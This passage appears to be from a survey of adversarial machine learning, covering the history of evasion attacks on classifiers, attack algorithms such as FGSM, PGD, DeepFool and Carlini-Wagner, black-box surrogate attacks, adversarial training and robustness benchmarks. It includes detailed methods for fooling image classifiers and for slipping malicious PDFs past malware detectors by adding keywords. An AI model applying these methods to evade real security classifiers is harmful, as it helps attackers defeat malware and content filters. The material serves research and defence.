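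The xᵢ are n legitimate samples that the attacker has collected. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and decreases with distance at a rate set by h. The sum estimates the density of legitimate samples around x, so the term pulls the search towards inputs that resemble them. The constant λ sets the strength of this pull. Biggio and colleagues call the term "mimicry", after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. The term makes the search path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

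They first showed the attack on a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack altered a "3" until the SVM classified it as a "7". The changes could total at most 5,000 grey levels across the 784 pixels, an average of about 6 per pixel, or enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the altered image looked only slightly like a 7, but the SVM still reliably misclassified it. With that term weighted at λ = 10, the image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

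The main experiment was on PDF malware. Each file was represented by how many times it contained each of about 100 keywords that name the objects inside it. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed the counts to increase. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained on half and tested on the other half, and set every classifier to flag 0.5% of the harmless files by mistake.

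With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past the linear SVM. In most cases the attack kept adding the same keyword, /Linearized, because it had the largest weight. The non-linear SVM withstood somewhat more changes. The neural networks, which had one hidden layer, seemed much more robust only because the search got stuck. The slope of their output contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so for many files there was almost no gradient to follow. Adding the density term gave the search a gradient to follow and made the attack much more effective. Biggio and colleagues also attacked through surrogate models trained on only 100 files, and without the density term this worked almost as often as attacking with full knowledge.

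### Smallest change or most confident error

Three months later, Szegedy and colleagues put their own formulation online.

| | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | the classifier's score | the size of the perturbation |
| Condition | distance of at most d_max | the chosen wrong label |
| Distance used | sum of the absolute changes (L1 norm) | L2 norm |
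| Search | gradient descent with projection | box-constrained L-BFGS |
| Models | two-class SVMs, networks with one hidden layer | AlexNet, QuocNet, small digit classifiers |
| Visibility | visible on the digit, not an issue for PDFs | imperceptible on photographs |
| Purpose | test the security of classifiers | find out what networks learn |

A linear classifier with two features shows how closely related the two searches are. Let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the starting score be 1. Under the L2 norm, both searches move the input in the direction opposite to w. The search for the smallest change stops when the score reaches zero, at a distance of 1/5 = 0.2. The search for the lowest score within a distance of 0.5 uses the full distance and reaches 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5. If the defender then blocks every input that scores above −0.1, the first input is blocked and the second still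 gets through.

On a non-linear model the two searches may find different points, but both follow the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. Szegedy and colleagues' constant c, which penalizes larger perturbations, limits their size much as d_max does. The algorithm is not a distinguishing feature either, because Biggio and colleagues list L-BFGS among the methods they could have used. The choice of norm does affect how an attack distributes its changes across features. Under an L1 limit, the best attack in the example puts the entire allowed change into the second feature, which has the larger weight, just as the PDF attack put most of its change into /Linearized.

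The larger difference is that Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of the perturbation as their result, while Biggio and colleagues increased the distance step by step to see how quickly each classifier failed. They say that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or costs. Visibility isn't a consideration, since nobody inspects the keyword counts of a PDF file.

### The dispute over who came first

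Biggio and Roli date the start of adversarial machine learning to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, and call the belief that it began in 2014 the primary misconception about the field. They also point to a 2007 workshop at a leading machine learning conference and to an annual security workshop that reached its tenth edition in 2017. The name also predates 2014, since *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, used it for an emerging field.

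Biggio and Roli describe the work of Szegedy and colleagues as a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. They complain mainly that researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered methods that the security literature already had, such as surrogate models and projected gradients. They also see little difference between training a network on adversarial examples and the way Dalvi and colleagues had adapted their filter to simulated attacks.

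There are three reasons to treat Szegedy and colleagues' work as a new beginning: the changes were imperceptible, the models were deep networks, and the examples transferred between networks trained on different data. The first is hard to dispute. Biggio and Roli themselves call the near-invisibility of the changes surprising, and nothing in the spam or PDF work would have led anyone to expect it of a leading image classifier. The second also holds. Biggio and Roli write that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against non-linear algorithms, but its digit experiment used a linear SVM, and its neural networks had a single hidden layer and classified PDF files.

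Transfer was only partly new. Biggio and colleagues had already misled classifiers in September 2013 with inputs computed on surrogates trained on other files. Each surrogate was the same type of classifier as its target, though, whereas Szegedy and colleagues also tried networks with different numbers and sizes of layers. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that state-of-the-art image networks fail on changes that people can't see. Szegedy recalls first noticing this in 2011, but Biggio and colleagues published a gradient attack on non-linear classifiers before his group did.

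### From a finding about stability to a threat

Researchers first reported imperceptible perturbations as a finding about how unstable deep networks are. The perturbations became a security problem when researchers described attackers who might exploit them. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, presented at a security conference in 2016, Papernot and colleagues classified these attackers by their goals and by how much they know about the model. In another 2016 paper, on a defence called distillation, Papernot and colleagues imagined a forger altering a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than the one written on it.

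Researchers soon proposed defences. By July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, most of them at Google, had counted well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it by at most ε under some norm, and succeeds if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers gave security as their reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to follow these rules. They sorted attackers by what inputs they can submit and looked for a plausible case of each kind.

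| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | no compelling case found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to people | a disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
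| Any input that carries a certain content or function | spam, malware |
| Any input at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. Attackers often benefit from being less conspicuous, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which an attack had to be undetectable to succeed. They add that shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large perturbation for most images under any of the usual norms.

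They then went through the scenarios that the defence papers cite. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better with a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, since it also defeats human reviewers. A bank teller who compares the image of the altered cheque with the amount paid would have the payment reversed.

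Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed makes some errors on ordinary images, so all are vulnerable to this attack. Many of the defences raise that error rate, which makes the model more vulnerable to this attack than it was without them.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, a model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Other researchers had tried to break it within that limit and failed. Gilmer's team ignored the limit and altered only background pixels, so that the digit stayed readable, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line at a random angle across the image. This needed no access to the model's weights or training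 data, and the median number of attempts before the model made a mistake was six.

The objection is more to the requirement that changes be small than to optimised attacks in general. Biggio and colleagues had already dropped the idea that the attacker wants the smallest change. The objection still partly applies to their limit on added keywords, because Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would make only small edits to a given file. Gilmer and colleagues treat the need to act in the physical world as a separate constraint, which can apply to any row of the table. A visible sticker on a sign is a more realistic attack than a subtle one, but knocking the sign over is still easier.

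Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of it, and the paper includes his reply. In his view, the number of errors a model makes on a standard test set matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Gradient attacks produce such errors, even if the inputs almost never occur by chance. He also defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may later prove relevant to security.

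A related defence is that the small perturbation was never meant to be realistic. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. They add that the solutions have not done so yet, and their own result with the altered backgrounds supports this. Carlini and colleagues instead defend norms by inferring failure against realistic changes from failure against small ones. Both claims can be true, and if they are, the small-perturbation test is useful for finding weak models but can't certify a strong one.

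Goodfellow advises weighing accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison he made with two co-authors between an undefended model and one trained to resist small perturbations. The defended model performs better only if an attacker who uses exactly that kind of perturbation is present at least 7.1% of the time.

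## How digital perturbations are computed

Szegedy and colleagues ran a separate L-BFGS search for every image they altered. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with a formula that needs only one gradient. Many later methods repeat this step, while others look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

### One step

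The formula is known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let g be the gradient of the loss L(θ, x, y) with respect to the pixels of the image x. For a small perturbation r,

L(θ, x + r, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢrᵢ

This first-order approximation treats the loss as if it rose or fell in a straight line. The attacker wants the largest possible rise under an L-infinity budget, so no rᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel, which means that the attacker can choose every rᵢ separately: +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is

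r = ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. For slopes of 5, 4, 0 and 10 and a budget of 0.02, r is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0.02) and the predicted rise is 0.02 × 19 = 0.38. Only the sign of a slope matters, so the pixel with slope 4 changes as much as the one with slope 10. Under an L2 budget, by contrast, the best perturbation is proportional to g. With the same L2 norm as before, it would be about (0.015, 0.012, 0, 0.029), for a predicted rise of 0.41.

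A linear score shows how such small changes add up. Suppose the score multiplies each of 150,528 inputs by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and sums the results, and the attacker may change each input by 2/255, or two grey levels. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only

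√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

The aligned changes therefore have √150,528 ≈ 388 times the effect of random ones, even though the change to each input is the same size in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, an aligned perturbation shifts the score by εmn. They thought this accumulation of small changes was also the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks.

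Perturbations can also be partly aligned with the adversarial direction. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) uses a single number to describe the range from uniform noise to full alignment. It compares several attacks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. An attack's success reflects the network's sensitivity to noisier perturbations only in some cases, so a high success rate doesn't by itself mean that the network is fragile under ordinary disturbances.

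Goodfellow and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The method is exact for a two-class linear classifier, because the loss depends on a single linear score. The error rate of their classifier for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

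A budget of 0.25 lets every pixel change by about 64 grey levels, and FGSM uses the full amount wherever the slope isn't zero. The distortion is roughly four times that of the smallest perturbations Szegedy and colleagues had found for digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this large budget by arguing that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. On an ImageNet photograph, they changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a much deeper network, with a budget of 0.007, which they equate with the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

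### Many small steps

For a deep network, the straight-line approximation is reliable only near the original image. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the loss for the first three grey levels and lowers it after that, FGSM with a budget of 8 brightens the pixel by 8 and far overshoots the peak. An attack that moves one level at a time and recomputes the gradient after every step stays close to the peak.

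This is the idea behind the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced before they turned to printed pictures:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α sign(∇_x L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, Clip resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range, to the nearest permitted value. If ε is 8, a pixel that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16, the attack computes 20 gradients, compared with one for a single-step attack.

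They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, another deep classifier. FGSM halved accuracy even at ε = 2, the smallest budget they tried, but larger budgets hardly reduced it further until ε reached 32. Accuracy then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where people can't recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM for budgets below 48, and its finer perturbations left the content of the images intact.

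Many of these errors were trivial, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that aims for the label with the lowest predicted probability. It made the network misclassify most images, even with fairly small perturbations.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that became standard, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its update is the same as in the basic iterative method, with a general projection in place of clipping:

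xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇_x L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π returns the nearest point within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this is the pixel-by-pixel clipping described above. For an L2 budget, it shrinks a perturbation that is too long without changing its direction. Biggio and colleagues had already used a projection in their 2013 attack. The search also starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and the attacker can repeat it from other random points.

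The loss has many local maxima, and a PGD run that gets stuck in a low one would make a network look safer than it is. To test whether this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at different points, in directions from the original image that were nearly perpendicular to each other, but the loss at these points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients won't find much higher maxima, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too. They acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima might still exist.

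Using more computation in an attack lowers the measured accuracy. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, FGSM left 95.6% of the digits correctly classified at ε = 0.3. One PGD run of 40 steps left 93.2%, and 20 runs of 100 steps left 89.3%. The last figure required up to 2,000 gradients per digit. Testing only with FGSM would have underestimated the network's error rate by more than half.

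### The shortest way to another label

FGSM and PGD are designed to raise the loss as far as possible within a given perturbation budget. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) needs no budget because, like the L-BFGS search, it looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label. Its purpose is to measure robustness on large datasets.

If the scores were linear functions of the pixels, the boundary between two labels would be flat, and the shortest way across would be a straight line perpendicular to it. DeepFool assumes this at each step. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the procedure, where f_k is the score of class k and k₀ is the current label:

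1. For every other class k, compute the gap between the scores, |f_k − f_k₀|, and the difference between their gradients, w_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_k₀.
2. Choose the class with the smallest |f_k − f_k₀| / ‖w_k‖₂, which is the distance to its boundary if the boundary is flat.
3. Add |f_k − f_k₀| w_k / ‖w_k‖₂² to the image.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new image.

The nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second most likely class. Suppose "cat" trails the current label by 1 and its gradient difference has length 2, while "fox" trails by 2 but has a gradient difference of length 10. The boundary with "cat" is 0.5 away and the one with "fox" is 0.2 away, so DeepFool moves the image towards "fox". Because it always moves towards the nearest boundary, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the image gets. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial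 Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, notes this restriction. The steps can also shrink towards zero as the image approaches a boundary, so CleverHans has a setting to prevent that.

Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2016 also looks for a small perturbation, but it keeps the distance and the wrong label in one formula, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) states a version that accepts any wrong label. With Z_k for the score (logit) of class k and x′ for the altered image, it amounts to

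minimise ‖x′ − x‖ + c · max(Z_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} Z_k(x′), −κ)

The second term measures how far the score of the correct class y exceeds the highest score among the other classes. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the lead is 2. With κ = 0, the term stays at zero once another class matches the correct class's score, and the search then only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the search continues until another class leads by κ, which produces a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation. The constant c now multiplies this term instead of the distance, so the smallest perturbation comes from the smallest c that still produces an adversarial example.

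Using scores instead of probabilities also avoids the near-zero gradients that had stalled Biggio and colleagues' search on neural networks. The correct class's lead has a slope of 1 with respect to that class's score, however confident the network is. An attacker can also use Carlini and Wagner's penalty in PGD with a fixed budget, as Mądry and colleagues did in some of their tests.

Instead of minimizing L2 distance, an attacker can try to change as few pixels as possible, as Papernot and colleagues did in their 2015 paper. According to the formula in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), their method scores each pixel by multiplying how much brightening it raises the target class's output by how much brightening it lowers the other outputs combined. A pixel that raises the target output by 3 and lowers the others by a total of 2 scores 6, and a pixel that moves either in the wrong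 direction scores 0. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels first.

| Method | What it optimises | What it costs per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | approximate loss within an L-infinity budget | one gradient |
| Basic iterative method | loss within an L-infinity budget | one gradient per step |
| PGD | loss within any budget that allows a projection | one gradient per step, times the number of restarts |
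| DeepFool | L2 distance to the nearest other label | one gradient per candidate class at each step |
| Carlini and Wagner | distance plus the correct label's lead | a full search for every value of c |
| Papernot and colleagues | number of changed pixels | one gradient per class at each step |

A more recent method, RisingAttacK, extends the targeted attack from one label to a ranking of labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the attacker wants the network's top three guesses to be "car", "tree" and "table", in that order. The attack looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that makes "car" score higher than "tree", "tree" higher than "table", and "table" higher than every other label.

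Like DeepFool, RisingAttacK replaces the scores with linear functions at each step, which turns the ranking into a list of linear conditions on the pixels. Any part of the perturbation that affects none of these conditions only adds length, so the shortest solution omits it. That solution is a combination of a limited number of patterns, the right singular vectors of the matrix of conditions, so the attack has to find one coefficient per pattern instead of 150,528 pixel changes. It repeats the calculation at each new image, 30 or 60 times in all.

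Paniagua and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four undefended networks, with full access to their weights. For a single target label on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the 60-step version succeeded in 99.9% of attempts and took 0.6 seconds per image. The largest pixel change averaged 1.6 grey levels. Controlling all of the first 30 guesses took 17 seconds, and the largest pixel change averaged 13 grey levels. This succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 21% for their earlier method, QuadAttacK.

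They report that RisingAttacK consistently surpasses QuadAttacK, but this depends on a combined measure that multiplies the ratio of the success rates by the average ratio of the perturbation sizes. On ViT-B, a transformer network, the 60-step version of RisingAttacK placed five chosen labels in order in only 57% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. RisingAttacK still scores better on the combined measure for this network because its successful perturbations were smaller and the size comparison excludes failed attempts.

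### One perturbation for many images

The methods above compute a new perturbation for each image. In a 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others showed that a single pattern v, which they called a universal adversarial perturbation, can change the label a network gives to almost any photograph when added to it. Their procedure goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the procedure uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to v that changes it, then brings the sum back within the size limit.

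Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found a way to compute such patterns from few images. They looked for a v that strongly shifts the values in one of the network's hidden layers for all the sample images at once, assuming that a large shift there would also change the label. Patterns computed from only 64 images changed the network's answer for more than 60% of 50,000 images.

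Once the attacker has computed v, altering another photograph takes only one addition per pixel and no further access to the network, even if nobody had seen that photograph when v was computed.

### Attacks without the weights

Every method described so far uses the network's own gradient. An attacker who lacks the weights can use the gradient of a surrogate model instead. If the attacker can send images to the target and see the labels, they can train the surrogate on those images and labels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* describes a method from Papernot and colleagues in which the attacker first trains a surrogate on a small set of images labeled by the target. The attacker then repeatedly uses the surrogate's gradients to create new images by shifting existing ones in the directions where its output changes most, gets the target's labels for them, and retrains the surrogate. *Adversarial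 Attacks and Defences* notes that making many queries makes the attack easy to detect.

How well a surrogate works depends heavily on how similar it is to the target. Mądry and colleagues measured this using a seven-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist perturbations of up to 8 grey levels.

| Where the gradients came from | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
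| The target itself | 50.0% |
| A second network, trained to resist attacks in the same way | 64.2% |
| A second network of the same design with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Perturbations computed on the independently trained copy caused well over half as many additional errors as those computed with full access to the target. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network, which an outsider would be more likely to have, caused almost none. Because the target was defended, these results are little guide to how well perturbations transfer between two ordinary networks.

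An attacker can also estimate the gradient without a surrogate by querying the target, provided it returns probabilities. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it, and compares the two losses to get the slope for that value. A picture with 150,528 values requires 301,056 queries per gradient, so a practical attack has to estimate the slope along fewer directions. If the target returns only a label, slightly altering one pixel almost never changes that label, so the attacker has to try larger changes and keep those that work. The random lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across digits are a crude example.

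### Adversarial training

The main defence against all these attacks is to train the network on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with L-BFGS, but FGSM made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the original digit and one for the digit after an FGSM step. They recomputed the step for the current weights each time. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on unaltered digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, trained for longer, reached 0.78% on unaltered digits. When the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

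Training on random noise of the same size did not help. Two networks trained this way misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples, about as many as the undefended network. The worked example above suggests that this is because random changes mostly cancel in a sum over many inputs, so training hardly ever includes a difficult case.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

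min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{r within the budget} L(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep this worst loss low on average over the images. If the worst loss is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it. In practice, training alternates between running PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed and updating the weights on the altered images as in ordinary training.

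Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies the second step if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

The defence depended on how well the inner search found adversarial examples. Networks trained against FGSM with a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, but PGD still fooled them. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Training with seven PGD steps also requires about eight gradient computations for every weight update instead of one.

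On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. On MNIST, their network stayed accurate under attack up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. No defence can work at every budget because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey.

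### Robust accuracy up to 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, so a weak attack can overstate it. A public leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, therefore runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every network. In an edition with entries up to late 2020, four published defences, including two from leading conferences, scored between 0% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10. That was little or no better than an undefended network, which scored 0.00% despite classifying 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The network from Mądry and colleagues' paper scored 44.04%, not far below their own figure, which supports their confidence in PGD at least for that network. The best entry at the time scored 65.87%.

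Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue. The most robust ones were these:

| Data and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

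The rows are not directly comparable because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet budget is half as large. The L2 budget of 0.5 is also well below the L2 norm of about 1.74 produced by changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by 8/255.

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that suppresses small variations in the internal values of an adversarially trained network. The newest model in the catalogue also dates from 2024, so these were still the leading figures when Bunzel published in July 2026. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen by about 31 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, but AutoAttack still found an error for one picture in four, and a stronger attack could only lower the accuracy figures. The tasks are also narrow, with changes of at most 8 grey levels to small pictures in ten classes.

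Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Bunzel argues that papers on defences rarely show by how much. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average 5.85 points less accurate on these pictures than the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the gap was 13.06 points. Part of the ImageNet gap arises because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet models with an ordinary network of the same or the closest standard design, the average gap was 8.52 points.

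### What the attacks take for granted

The formulas in this section assume exact control of every pixel. This is clearest in FGSM, whose effect is the sum of many tiny changes that all have the right sign. DeepFool also depends on exact control, because its perturbation only just crosses a decision boundary, and a slightly altered perturbation may not cross it.

They also assume one fixed input, as the L-BFGS search did. A universal perturbation works on many photographs, but the attacker still adds it to each photograph pixel by pixel, in a fixed position.

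Finally, the perturbed image must reach the model unchanged. Even saving it as an ordinary image file can alter it, because the file stores only whole grey levels, so any change smaller than half a level is lost. Kurakin and colleagues observed in 2016 that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the model.

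## Why small perturbations change the output and carry over between models

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why almost every image has a very similar neighbour that the network misclassifies, and why a perturbation computed for one network often misleads another. Random noise of the same size does not mislead networks in these ways, so the explanation must also account for what is special about the directions that attacks find. Researchers have proposed several causes since 2013, and more than one may contribute. None was widely accepted by 2025, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025).

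### Pockets, linearity and tilted boundaries

The earliest explanation came in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare but densely scattered pockets, much like the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that labels an irrational number by its sign and gives a rational number the opposite label. The classifier is almost always right, but it makes errors arbitrarily close to every number. It's hard to see why training would produce such a strange rule, and Szegedy and colleagues pointed only to the strong non-linearity of deep networks. The conjecture also doesn't explain why two networks would share the same pockets.

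Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, rather than too nonlinear, so tiny changes aligned with the weights add up. This explains why a single gradient step often works and random noise does not. It also predicts that adversarial examples will carry over between models if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed.

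Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing because the score of the unaltered image can also grow with the number of pixels, leaving the ratio between the two unchanged. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified required an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 in both cases, so the classifier was hardly more fragile with 50 times as many pixels. However, they enlarged the digits by interpolation, which mostly adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so the test is weak evidence about images whose extra pixels carry new detail.

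Their other counterexample is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black or all white. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, at which point people can't tell the class either. So linearity alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples, which also depend on the weights the classifier has learned.

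Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary between two classes is often tilted so that it passes close to the data. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a second feature only varies between −0.01 and 0.01. If a classifier uses only the first feature, its boundary is 1 away from a typical cat. If the score is instead the first feature plus ten times the second, the second feature contributes at most 0.1, so the classifier still labels every animal correctly. But the boundary is now only 1/√101 ≈ 0.1 away from that cat. An attacker can cross it by changing mainly the second feature, by about ten times the largest value that feature takes in the data.

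For linear classifiers, they showed that this tilt of the boundary can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong without affecting accuracy, and that stronger regularisation reduces it. This fits the 2013 result in which strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion a linear model could withstand. The evidence for deep networks is less direct. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. The account also doesn't explain why two networks should tilt their boundaries in the same direction, unless something in the data leads them to.

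### Errors in high dimensions

Another possible cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose images are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, but at least half of all points lie within about 0.023 of an error, and 99% lie within about 0.047.

On a unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in size. Suppose the points a classifier gets wrong are the 1% with the largest first coordinate, which form a cap on the sphere where that coordinate is above about 0.023. Half of all points have a positive first coordinate, so they need to move by no more than about 0.023 to reach the cap. By the isoperimetric inequality, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*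 (2019) applies to this setting, any other set of errors of the same size would have at least as many points near it.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied this effect with a network that had to tell apart two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They argued that a classifier loses much of its robustness if it misclassifies even a small fraction of the inner sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that if a class takes up enough of a sphere, nearly all of its points lie close to the class boundary, whatever shape the boundary has.

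The argument of *Adversarial Spheres* doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and the two spheres can be separated perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to build a robust classifier for them, although standard networks had been very hard to make robust on this task in high dimensions. A more serious problem for the argument is that photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. They may occupy a much smaller, structured part of the space, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that the geometric result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The result also doesn't predict that adversarial examples will transfer between models, because each classifier must have errors near most points, but two classifiers could have them in different places.

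### Perturbations as useful patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image within the budget. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful. For example, if the average is 0.2 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.3, the feature helps classify ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack.

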